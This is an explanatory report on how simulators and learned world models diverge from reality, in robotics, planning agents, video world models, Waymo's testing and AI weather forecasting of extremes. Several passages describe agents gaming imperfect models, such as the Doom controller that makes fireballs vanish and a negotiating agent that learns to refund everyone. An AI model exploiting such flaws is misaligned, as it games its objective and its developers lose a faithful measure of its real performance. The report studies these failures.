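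In two trials, the operator had to stop Spot because it was about to walk into a glass wall. The depth camera had not detected the glass, so the navigation software planned a path through it, and Spot's own collision detection did not react. Motion blur also made the robot miss large objects such as bins until the researchers lowered the confidence threshold for reporting them.

### How well simulators rank robot policies

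A developer choosing between policies can use a simulator whose scores are too high, as long as the policy that scores best in it is also best on the real robot. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators for this purpose. The researchers tested five vision-language-action policies, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements, on nine tabletop tasks. They did 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs, varying the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction and the objects. The table gives the correlation between simulated and real scores.

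| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording | Unseen objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.241 | 0.858 | 0.987 | 0.814 | 0.725 |
| SIMPLER | 0.701 | 0.420 | 0.086 | not tested | 0.402 |
| REALM | 0.672 | 0.865 | 0.722 | 0.882 | 0.785 |

VLA-Arena's scores tracked the real scores almost perfectly when the wording changed but very poorly when the appearance changed, a difference that is lost in a single average. Each correlation also depends on only five policies, and each policy's real score for one type of change comes from about 45 runs, so policies with similar abilities could easily swap ranks by chance.

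The low figure for SIMPLER conflicts with the paper that introduced it, *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, which reports a strong correlation across more than 1,500 paired runs on two types of robot. Both results could be right, because a correlation applies to the policies, robots and tasks tested, and these were different. Correlations also tend to be higher when the policies differ widely in skill. Results varied by task in *MolmoSpaces* (2026), where the correlation with 752 real attempts at picking up objects was 0.96, while the results for opening and closing things were positive but less certain.

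Giving the policies a little training in REALM before testing them there raised the average correlation between simulated and real results from 0.785 to 0.878. Without this training, a policy may score badly because the simulator's graphics are unfamiliar, which doesn't affect how it will perform on a real table. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* warns that too much training lowers the correlation, because the policies start to repeat fixed movements.

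Nobody has a general rule for how accurate a simulator must be. *Reticulating Splines*, a set of lecture notes on control, mentions a self-driving system that performed just as well with a simple, inaccurate model of the car's motion as with a more accurate one.

### Why walking transfers better than hammering

Robots that learned to walk in simulation now often walk well on real ground. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Lee (2026) describes a robot from the company Figure that did so "with no tweaks or changes". He contrasts walking with hammering a nail, and quotes Brian Machado, the head of another robotics company, who says "the floor doesn't do anything".

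A walking robot mostly has to control its own body, which engineers can measure in advance, although real floors can be slippery or covered in debris. Its feet touch the ground in only a few places. If one foot lands two centimetres off target, the robot can correct the error with its next step.

How a hammer moves in the hand depends on the friction at every finger. A small error in the grip changes the angle of the swing, and the hammer misses the nail if its head is off by two centimetres. When it hits, the impact may shift the grip before the next blow.

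Soft objects are harder to simulate than rigid ones. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a hammer. A towel represented as a grid of 50 by 50 points needs 7,500 numbers for its position alone, and the simulator must also calculate how the cloth stretches, folds and rubs against itself. Developers can randomise the cloth's stiffness, but this helps only if the simulator can represent folds.

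OpenAI and ByteDance each trained a robot hand in simulation to manipulate a cube. Lee's conclusion that developers can train robots in simulation to run, jump and dance, but not to manipulate objects, is therefore too strong. A cube is rigid and has a simple shape, so these results don't extend to towels. Lee's hammering example is also weaker than it seems, because the clip shows a simulated hand that learned an awkward grip through trial and error. It illustrates how reinforcement learning can find odd solutions, but not how they fail on a real hand.

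Touch-sensing hardware also limits robot manipulation, and a perfect simulator would not fix that. *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* notes that human hands have about 17,000 touch sensors, and that the tiny sensors some companies have built into robot fingertips can't yet withstand heavy use.

### Whether office work has the same gap

Lee argues that AI agents face a reality gap in office work too. He says AI systems have improved quickly at Go, programming and mathematics because developers can reproduce these tasks almost exactly in training. The rules of Go are the same in practice games and real ones, and a program can check a mathematical proof written in the formal language Lean. Most office jobs involve other people and the wider world, which are nearly impossible to simulate. He therefore doubts that AI will cause massive disruption in other professions in 2027 or 2028.

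Aljalbout and colleagues report that robotics simulators usually represent people as simple agents with preset movements and reactions, and that a policy can learn to take advantage of them. An AI agent that practises negotiating with simulated customers could do the same. If those customers always accept a refund, the agent may learn to offer refunds to everyone.

The comparison fits office software less well. A robot needs a simulated hand because practice on a real one is slow and risky, but an AI agent can practise with the same spreadsheet program that an office uses. The agent's commands have the same effect in training as at work, so there is no equivalent of a real motor's delays.

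Lee's argument also combines two problems, an inaccurate environment and the difficulty of judging results. A developer can reproduce every file and email behind a legal memo and still have no automatic way to tell whether the advice is good. The difficulty of judging results also arises in programming, because the rules of Python determine exactly what a program does but not whether it does what the customer needed. Smith made the same distinction with his factoring program.

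The slow impact of AI on other professions may have different causes. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a 2026 keynote talk, the leader of a Princeton team that evaluates AI agents stresses that deployment depends on more than capability. An employer could take years to reorganise work around an agent that already does the job well. The gap between simulated and real tasks may also shrink. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robotics to rely more on reinforcement learning in simulators built from real-world data. Developers of office agents could likewise build practice tasks from records of real work.

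Researchers could test this directly with Kadian's method, by giving a group of agents the same kinds of tasks in an artificial office and in a real one and checking whether the agents that did best in the artificial office also did best in the real one. If Lee is right, the correlation between performance in the two offices would be high for tasks that involve only files and software, and lower for tasks that depend on how other people respond.

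## Agents that plan inside learned models

Engineers write most robot simulators by hand, as equations for how things move and touch. An agent can also learn a simulator from experience, in the form of a world model, which is a neural network trained to predict what an environment does next, often given an action. A learned world model can cover things that nobody has good equations for, and the agent can try out actions in it before taking one for real. But its predictions are reliable only in situations similar to its training data, and a search for high-scoring actions often leads away from those situations.

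Developers first let the agent act, often at random, and record each situation, the action taken, and what followed. They then train a network to predict the next situation and the reward. They can predict many steps ahead by feeding each prediction back into the network with another action.

Some agents use these predictions to plan as they act. Such an agent generates perhaps a hundred sequences of actions, runs each through the network, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted reward. It then observes the real result and plans again. Developers can also train a policy entirely inside the network, then transfer it to the real environment. Both methods are vulnerable to model exploitation, which also caused the simulated robots to slide along walls.

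### A video game learned from recordings

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent on a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An agent solves the task if it averages more than 750 over 100 runs.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained two networks on 10,000 runs of random play in a video game. The first compressed each video frame into 64 numbers. The second took these numbers and the player's move, and predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They then trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters to choose the moves. Without using the actual game, a program tested many versions of the controller inside the second network and generated new versions similar to those that survived longest.

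In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from firing during some runs. When a fireball began to form, the right movement made it vanish. Nothing like this happens in the actual game. The prediction network had learned from random play, and the controller had found movements whose effects the network mispredicted in the player's favour. The controller also received the network's internal memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the memory of the game engine. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the episode, describes such an agent as optimising against the quirks of a neural network.

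Ha and Schmidhuber made the model more random to make its flaws harder to exploit. Their network predicts several possible next frames with a probability for each, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and ran each one 100 times in the actual game. The figures after ± show how much the scores varied between runs.

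| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best score on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the player did. Almost any controller got a perfect score there, so training did not favour one that dodged. The trained controller did slightly worse in the actual game than random play. Unlike in the trick with the vanishing fireballs, the controller did not have to find a flaw in the model.

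At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the game, and the controller trained in it beat the leaderboard. The controller learned to dodge even though the model still had serious errors, including the wrong number of monsters. With too much randomness, according to the companion paper *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the player sometimes dies in the model through bad luck alone, which teaches the controller nothing.

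Only the actual-game scores in the right-hand column show which temperature was best. A developer who chose by the score inside the model would have picked 0.10, which did worst of the five in the actual game. The method saved a great deal of practice in the actual game, but choosing which model to use still required testing there.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Planning can make a model's errors worse even if the errors are random. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that would each earn 50 points in reality. The model's estimate for each plan has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The model is right on average, but the planner chooses the plan with the highest estimate. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 25 points, so the chosen plan's estimate averages about 75 points, although the plan would earn only 50.

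| Number of plans compared | Average error in the chosen plan's estimate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5s |
| 100 | 2.5s |
| 1,000 | 3.2s |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9s |

Searching is still worthwhile if some plans really are better than others, even though the chosen plan tends to earn less than predicted. If the model's errors and the plans' true values both have a standard deviation of s, the model overrates the best-looking of 100 plans by about 1.8s on average, but that plan is also about 1.8s better than a typical one. If the errors are much larger than the real differences between plans, the chosen plan's predicted advantage is mostly error.

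Real planners can fare better or worse than this example. Similar plans share errors, so 100 of them may give the planner far fewer than 100 independent chances to find a large error. But a normally distributed error rarely exceeds four standard deviations, while a network's error in an unfamiliar situation has no such limit. Training also concentrates each new round of attempts around the ones that scored well, so once one controller finds a movement that removes fireballs, later controllers will repeat it.

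### How small errors add up

A model that predicts many steps ahead uses its own predictions as input, so an early error affects every later prediction. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict a planet's next position from its earlier ones, then gave it 50 points of an orbit and had it generate the next 50. The first error was small, but the errors grew until the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. The network had seen only correct positions in training, so it had never learned to recover from a slightly wrong one. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to the training positions largely fixed the problem.

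A result called the simulation lemma puts a limit on how far such errors can mislead an agent about the value of a policy. The value is the total reward the policy is expected to earn, with each later step counting for less by a discount factor γ. The lemma measures the model's error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the model and the real environment give to each possible next state:

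d = ½ Σ |P_model(next state) − P_real(next state)|

Let d be this distance for the state and action where it is largest. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model has them right, then for any policy

|value in the model − real value| ≤ γ × d / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, the term 1 / (1 − γ)² is 10,000, or 100 × 100. One factor of 100 arises because roughly 100 steps count towards the total, and the model can be wrong at each one. The other arises because one wrong step can lose all the later reward, which is at most 100.

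Suppose an agent earns one point per step while it survives. At every step it has a small chance of a fatal accident, which the model omits. The model predicts a value of 100 in every case.

| Chance of an accident per step | Real value | Model's overestimate | Limit from the lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 50.3 | 49.7 | 99 |

For small errors the overestimate comes close to the limit, so the factor of 10,000 is not overly cautious. At an error of 1 percent, the limit is nearly as large as the highest possible value, so the lemma rules out almost nothing. The distance also exaggerates how much some models' errors matter. A model that always predicts a ball's position one millimetre too far left has the maximum distance of 1, even if a millimetre makes no difference to the task.

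The lemma requires d to be small in every state and for every action. Developers usually measure a network's average error on recorded data, which can be tiny even when the network is badly wrong in situations that are rare in the data. This gap matters because a planner may select actions that lead to exactly those situations.

### Remedies and their limits

Developers can train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and average their predictions. If the errors of five such networks are independent, averaging reduces the amount by which the top-rated of 100 plans is overrated from 2.5s to about 1.1s. But networks trained on the same records tend to make the same mistakes. If the records contain no examples of the player moving in a certain way, all five may make the same wrong prediction about that move, and the average will be no better than any one of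 them.

Developers can use the disagreement between the networks as a rough measure of uncertainty and subtract it from the predicted reward. Suppose a familiar plan has a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 1, and an unfamiliar plan has a reward of 14 and an uncertainty of 3. Subtracting the uncertainty once leaves 9 and 11, so the agent tries the unfamiliar plan. Subtracting three times the uncertainty leaves 7 and 5, so the agent keeps to the familiar plan, even if the unfamiliar one is actually better. The penalty doesn't help where the networks all make the same error. If they all overestimate a plan's reward, the planner will favour that plan because it has a high predicted reward and a low penalty. Ha and Schmidhuber judged that uncertainty estimates in earlier systems had reduced this exploitation of model errors but not eliminated it.

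A shorter planning horizon leaves less time for errors to build up. Without discounting, the error over H steps is at most d × H(H − 1) / 2. If d is 0.1 percent, that is 0.045 points out of a possible 10 for a ten-step plan, and about 5 out of 100 for a hundred-step plan. An agent that plans ten steps, takes one and looks again can also correct its course. However, it can't account for anything after the tenth step, such as a dead end farther down a corridor. Developers often add an estimate of how good the final position is, but the agent has to learn that estimate too, and it can be wrong.

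The most direct remedy is to run the new policy in the real environment, add the results to the data, and retrain the model. If a controller relies on making fireballs vanish in the model, the new data will soon include cases where they don't vanish. Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repeating this cycle for harder tasks, where random play never reaches most of the environment. They also suggested rewarding the agent for visiting situations that the model predicts badly. Each retrained model can have new flaws, so one round may not be enough, and every round needs a setting in which the agent can fail safely. The new data can also miss rare events. An event that happens in one run out of 10,000 has about a 90 percent chance of not appearing in 1,000 new runs.

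### A network that predicts orbits without Newton's law

All these remedies try to reduce errors in a model's predictions. But a model may predict very well and still have learned something too narrow for an agent's purposes. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions accurately by fitting ellipses to their paths. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems.

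In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked which of the two a neural network resembles when it learns from orbits. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network predicted the next bin as a language model predicts the next word. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that assumes the planets don't move.

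The researchers tested what the network had learned by giving it 100 small new tasks. The right answer in each task was a simple function of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine what happens next in Newton's mechanics. The researchers trained a copy of the network on 100 examples of each task, then tested it on new cases. A network that relied on Newton's quantities should give similar answers for orbits in similar states, but this one often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

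The researchers also trained the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. A program then searched for a short formula that reproduced the network's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five did not include the distance. When the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times, so the task was feasible.

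Similarly, networks trained on the board game Othello almost always chose legal moves. But when researchers trained them further to output the position of the pieces, some often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. They had learned enough about the board to choose a next move, which was all their original training required.

The researchers also tested three language models from the first half of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received a planet's path and ten force values and had to predict the remaining values, and the predictions were mostly poor. This is weaker evidence, because the test covered only five solar systems and the prompt did not say that the values were forces. The models have also had several successors since then.

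### Does the network lack a world model?

The main objection is that the test damaged the network. In *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment without changing the trained network. They fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal activity, to the gravitational force. On 50 sets of orbits unlike those in training, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After they retrained the whole network to predict force, as Vafa's team did, the correlation was 0.05. The retraining data included only one value for the star's mass, and the network lost some of its information about speed and distance.

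The probe shows that the network contained information about force, so it is hard to argue that the network had learned nothing about gravity. The reading was approximate, with an average error of about 25 percent. It also does not show that the network used this information to predict orbits. Vafa and colleagues had anticipated this limitation, pointing out that probing can't identify which of the many things readable from a network are the ones it uses.

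Liu and colleagues accept that the original network did not learn Newton's law, but they attribute this to how its developers set it up. The 7,000 bins start out as unrelated symbols, so the network has to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Even after training, it had learned only a rough map of space. Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with ordinary coordinates and varied how many past positions the network received. With only two, a linear probe recovered the force almost perfectly. With 100, the probe recovered the force less well but the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly. The network given 100 positions relied on Kepler's ellipses rather than Newton's force, and it also predicted orbits more accurately.

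An ellipse is a model of an orbit, which weakens the claim that the network has no world model. Vafa and colleagues tested specifically for Newton's model, and they acknowledge that their method requires someone to name a candidate model first. A commentator in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* also objects to their calling the network a "foundation model", a term for large models with a wide range of uses. The objection is fair, because results from a network trained only on orbits tell us little about one trained on much of the internet.

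The practical problem remains despite these objections. People often retrain a network on a small new task, so if retraining destroys what it learned about gravity, its users can't rely on that knowledge. Kepler's ellipses are also less useful to an agent than to an astronomer. They predict where an undisturbed planet will be, but a spacecraft that fires its engine leaves its ellipse, and its past positions no longer determine its path. A model based on forces can add the engine's thrust to the pull of gravity. None of these experiments included actions, so they don't show how badly an ellipse-fitting network would plan.

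### Video models as test tracks for robots

Networks that generate video can also act as world models if developers train them to respond to actions. Because they learn from pictures, without equations for mass or friction, it is unclear how much physics they learn. Internò and colleagues tested this on a related kind of network, which predicts simulated gas frame by frame. In new conditions, the best network's internal activity tracked the total internal energy of a turbulent gas with a correlation of 0.83, and that of a giant star with 0.91. For an exploding star, where the networks also predicted the next frame badly, no correlation was much above 0.2. Retraining raised the correlation to 0.71, which made a poor model look better than it was.

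For a robot developer, the more useful test is whether a policy does as well in the video model as on the real machine. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, makes this comparison. The team further trained Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on recordings of robots. Given four camera views of the scene and a sequence of planned arm positions, the resulting model generates the video that the cameras should record. The policy responds to the generated frames with new movements, and after eight seconds a person judges whether the task succeeded.

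Researchers compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, and ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots in total. In familiar scenes, a video model ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real ones. A model that underestimates success on average can still miss a particular danger, so this error isn't a dependable safety margin.

The team then edited the scenes by adding toys, changing the background, or asking the robot to handle an object it had never seen. For the best policy, the video model correctly predicted that new objects would reduce success the most and extra toys the least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, based on only four kinds of change.

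They also report a measure of ranking errors called mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference in success rate between that policy and any other that the model put in the wrong order with it, then averages these differences. If three policies succeed 50, 60 and 80 percent of the time and the model swaps the first two, the violations are 10, 10 and 0 percentage points, which average 6.7. The result for the edited scenes was 0.06, or 6 points.

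These results are encouraging, but the test was mild. The policies were trained outside the video model, so they had no chance to learn its flaws. If the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, choosing the best of eight policies overrates the chosen policy by at most about 1.4 standard deviations of the error, on average. Training a policy inside the model would search through far more candidates, and a good ranking of policies trained elsewhere does not show that the model would stay accurate during that search.

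The video model also helped find dangerous behaviour. The team generated scenes with hazards such as knives or a person's hand, and gave ambiguous instructions to see what the robot would do. They then reproduced some of the unsafe behaviour with real robots. Errors in the model matter less here, because a developer can check each suspected failure. Finding no failures in the model is much weaker evidence of safety, since nobody knows how many real ones it would miss.

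### Waymo's simulated elephants

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses a learned world model to test its driving software (Waymo, 2026). It adapted Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes, to produce both camera images and lidar (laser-scanned) distance measurements. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo expects the model to help it expand into more markets.

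Engineers can use a recorded drive to simulate what would have happened if the car had kept going instead of yielding. Older methods that reconstruct a scene from recordings fail when the new route strays too far from the original, because the cameras never captured what is there. Waymo's model generates the missing parts, which look realistic but may not match the actual street. The other drivers' reactions are also predictions. Waymo says longer simulations are harder to keep stable, although a more efficient version of the model can run them.

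The model can also show events that Waymo's cars have rarely encountered, such as a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant in the road. Genie 3 learned what these look like from a huge collection of ordinary videos, which contain no lidar data. Waymo therefore had to train the model further to produce lidar measurements, and it extrapolates those for an elephant from what it learned about other objects.

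Waymo's announcement shows many simulated scenes of rare events but gives no figures comparing the driving software's performance in the model with its performance on the road. For common situations, Waymo could make that comparison using its records of nearly 200 million miles of driving without a human at the wheel. It could also stage some rare events on a closed track, such as furniture falling from a truck. Tornadoes and encounters with elephants are harder to stage, so the model is least tested on the kinds of events Waymo most needs it to simulate. Learned weather models are similarly hard to test on storms stronger than any in their records.

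## AI weather models and storms stronger than any in their training data

Weather forecasters already use learned models every day, and decades of records let researchers check how these models handle rare events.

A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere on a three-dimensional grid. A supercomputer uses equations for how air moves and exchanges heat to advance the grid in small time steps. The equations hold for any temperature or wind speed, although the program has to approximate anything smaller than a grid cell, such as a single cloud. An AI weather model starts from the same kind of estimate but usually contains no such equations. Instead, a neural network trained on past weather predicts the grid some hours ahead, often six, then uses that prediction as its next input.

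Most of these networks are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ERA5 combines observations with a physics-based model, so AI forecasts still depend on such models.

ECMWF has run an AI model, AIFS, since February 2025 and an ensemble version since July 2025. An ensemble is a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in the model itself. The spread between them indicates how uncertain the forecast is. ECMWF reports that both versions beat its physics-based forecasts on most measures, and it upgraded both in 2026. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025. According to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper found that the company's model forecast cyclones three days ahead as well as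 earlier models did two days ahead.

On ordinary days, AI weather models clearly outperform physics-based ones. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared ensemble forecasts of temperature over land for 2022 in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. Three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 scored 25 percent better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and another AI model, WeatherGen, scored 17 percent better.

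### Removing the strongest storms

A "gray swan" is a weather event that is physically possible but absent from the records. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial gray swans by leaving strong storms out of the training data. They used FourCastNet, an AI weather model that takes relatively little compute to train, and ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015.

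Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, are stronger when the air pressure at their centre is lower. The researchers deleted from the training data every moment when sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data and nearly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. For comparison, they also used the full dataset and a version with a quarter of the data deleted at random but the strong storms kept. They trained five networks on each dataset, starting from different random weights.

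The test cases were 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5, which corresponds roughly to Category 5. One was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day in 2023. Each of the five networks forecast Lee from 51 slightly different starting conditions, giving 255 forecasts per version. In almost all the forecasts from the two versions trained on strong storms, Lee's pressure fell below 970 hPa, though about a day late. In every forecast from the version trained without them, Lee weakened at first and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. That version predicted a moderate Category 3 storm, with a minimum pressure at least 10 hPa too high.

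The other storms showed the same pattern. When the researchers started a forecast from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, the network predicted that it would weaken. None of its forecasts reached the lowest pressure observed. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

Forecasters would have had no warning of the error. None of the 255 forecasts had Lee reaching Category 5, so comparing the networks would not have revealed the error. The network also predicted global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the fully trained version. A cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

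The reduced training data still contained pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics. Those storms did not help the network, probably because they get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses. The network did learn from strong tropical storms in another ocean. When the researchers removed such storms only from the western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic, it correctly predicted that every test storm there would strengthen, and many of its forecast pressures were well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, it did about as well as the version trained on all the data.

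FourCastNet could therefore apply what it had learned about strong cyclones to a new place, but could not extrapolate from weak cyclones to strong ones. Sun and colleagues expect the same of other AI weather models because those models learn in a similar way. That is plausible, but the experiment covered only one early model and one type of event.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, first released in August 2025, tested more models on more types of weather. For each grid cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017, the period on which most of the models had trained. They collected every case in 2018 and 2020 that broke one of these records. On land outside Antarctica, they found 162,751 heat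 records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. One heatwave can account for many of these, because it breaks records in neighbouring cells and at successive times.

Over all cases in 2020, the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi had smaller errors at most lead times than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The exception was Pangu-Weather on temperature. On the record-breaking cases, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead.

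The AI models predicted too few records and made them too mild. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, as if the forecasts had an "implicit (soft) cap" near that record. HRES's errors grew much less.

### Why the average score hides this

Zhang and colleagues' data cover 244,450 land cells twice a day, or about 179 million cases in 2020. About one in 1,100 was a heat record. In the following example, which uses that proportion and invented errors, each model makes 1,100 forecasts, one of them for a record-breaking case. The last column is the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error.

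| Model | Error in the 1,099 ordinary cases | Error in the record case | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 °C | 3.0 °C | 2.00 °C |
| B | 1.8 °C | 6.0 °C | 1.81 °C |

Model B looks about 10 percent better overall, although its error is twice as large in the case that matters most. Squaring the errors gives large ones extra weight, but not nearly enough to change the ranking. Model B's error in the record case would have to reach about 29 °C for the two models to score the same.

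Training has the same problem, because it adjusts the network to reduce its average error on past weather. If the training data included extremes as rare as these, halving model B's error on them, from 6 °C to 3 °C, would improve the average squared error no more than reducing its ordinary error by 0.007 °C would. Events stronger than any in the training data have no effect on the average.

A weather forecast at least doesn't change the weather, whereas a planning agent's own actions can lead it into such rare cases.

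### Forecasting an average or a range

Two studies from October 2026 argue that the record comparison was unfair to the AI models. Developers trained those models to minimise squared error, and the forecast that does so is the average of all possible outcomes. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be anywhere from 36 to 44 °C, the best such forecast is 40 °C. If the old record is 41 °C, the days that break it average 42.5 °C, so the forecast is on average 2.5 °C too low on those days. On days that break the record by at least 2 °C, it is on average 3.5 °C too low. The error grows with the margin even though no other forecast would have a lower expected squared error and there is no cap on the temperatures the model can forecast.

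HRES simulates one possible future, so it can predict an extreme that an average would smooth away. Because selecting cases by outcome can distort a comparison, Zhang and colleagues also used measures that count false alarms, and HRES still performed better. They expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble predicting record-breaking events because those ensembles learn from the same data.

The new studies found otherwise for heat. Wessel and colleagues counted how often a record temperature in 2022 exceeded the predictions of every ensemble member, in forecasts made 12 hours to five days ahead.

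| Ensemble | Heat records above every member |
|---|---|
| ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | 39–45% |
| The same ensemble with a statistical correction | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% |

The physics-based ensemble missed many records because its members were too similar and often too cool. A fairly simple correction based on its past errors removed most of these misses. But on a score that also penalises false alarms, the correction improved three-day forecasts of records by only 14 percent, compared with 21 percent for WeatherGen and 24 percent for WeatherNext 2.

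*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI ensembles with the physics-based one and found that the AI ensembles had a similar advantage for heat and cold. Three of them also predicted wind records better, but the fourth, a reduced version of the GenCast model, did worse. In forecasts made two days ahead, the AI ensembles' advantage for heat grew from 18–34 percent to 55–62 percent as the researchers raised the threshold further above the old record.

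The larger figures do not show that the AI models predicted the worst heat better, because only 28 cases passed the highest threshold and much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. In those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's error was about 18 percent larger than the physics-based ensemble's. Avoiding false alarms helps because people may ignore warnings that are often wrong, but it is a different skill from predicting a disaster that does happen.

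### Disagreement about which records fell

The studies also had to choose what to count as the true weather. ERA5 and the operational analysis used to start ECMWF's forecasts are both estimates that combine observations with a physics-based model, and they often differ on extremes. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 record-breaking cases in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 in both.

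Zhang and colleagues had followed the usual practice of checking AI models against ERA5 but HRES against the operational analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues checked all the models against both datasets. For temperature records, the three AI models had smaller errors than HRES against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors against the operational analysis. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors against both.

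Measurements from weather stations give a more direct test. At 5,778 stations, Wessel and colleagues found that 62–63 percent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 50–52 percent for the AI ensembles. AI models therefore seem better at forecasting record heat, though both kinds of model miss many records at individual stations.

### A local record may be familiar elsewhere

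These results are compatible with the removed-storms experiment. A temperature can break the record in London and still be common in Spain, so global training data probably includes similar heat. Van Velthoven and colleagues make this point about their own test. Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones across the entire tropics from the training data, so the network had no similar storms to learn from. It did much better when strong cyclones from another ocean remained in the data. GraphCast also predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because similar events had occurred in other regions.

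Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025 with winds of about 185 miles per hour, is an encouraging case, but it was not a gray swan because it only tied the record for the strongest Atlantic hurricane at landfall. WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026) reports that the National Hurricane Center said AI models had identified the storm's likely track and intensity earlier than some traditional models, but warned against judging them by one storm. The centre's director later said its human forecasters had been more accurate, according to WLRN's *Hurricane season arrives with new forecast tools, ongoing worries about research cuts* (2026).

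*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, found that AI models are better at predicting where cyclones go than how strong they become. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted locations better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN and GenCast tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10 percent of the reference. ERA5 also understates cyclone winds, so the AI models may have learned part of this error from their training data.

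AI weather models can also do poorly on storms with unusual paths. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall from 2020 to 2024, but did worse than those models on rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

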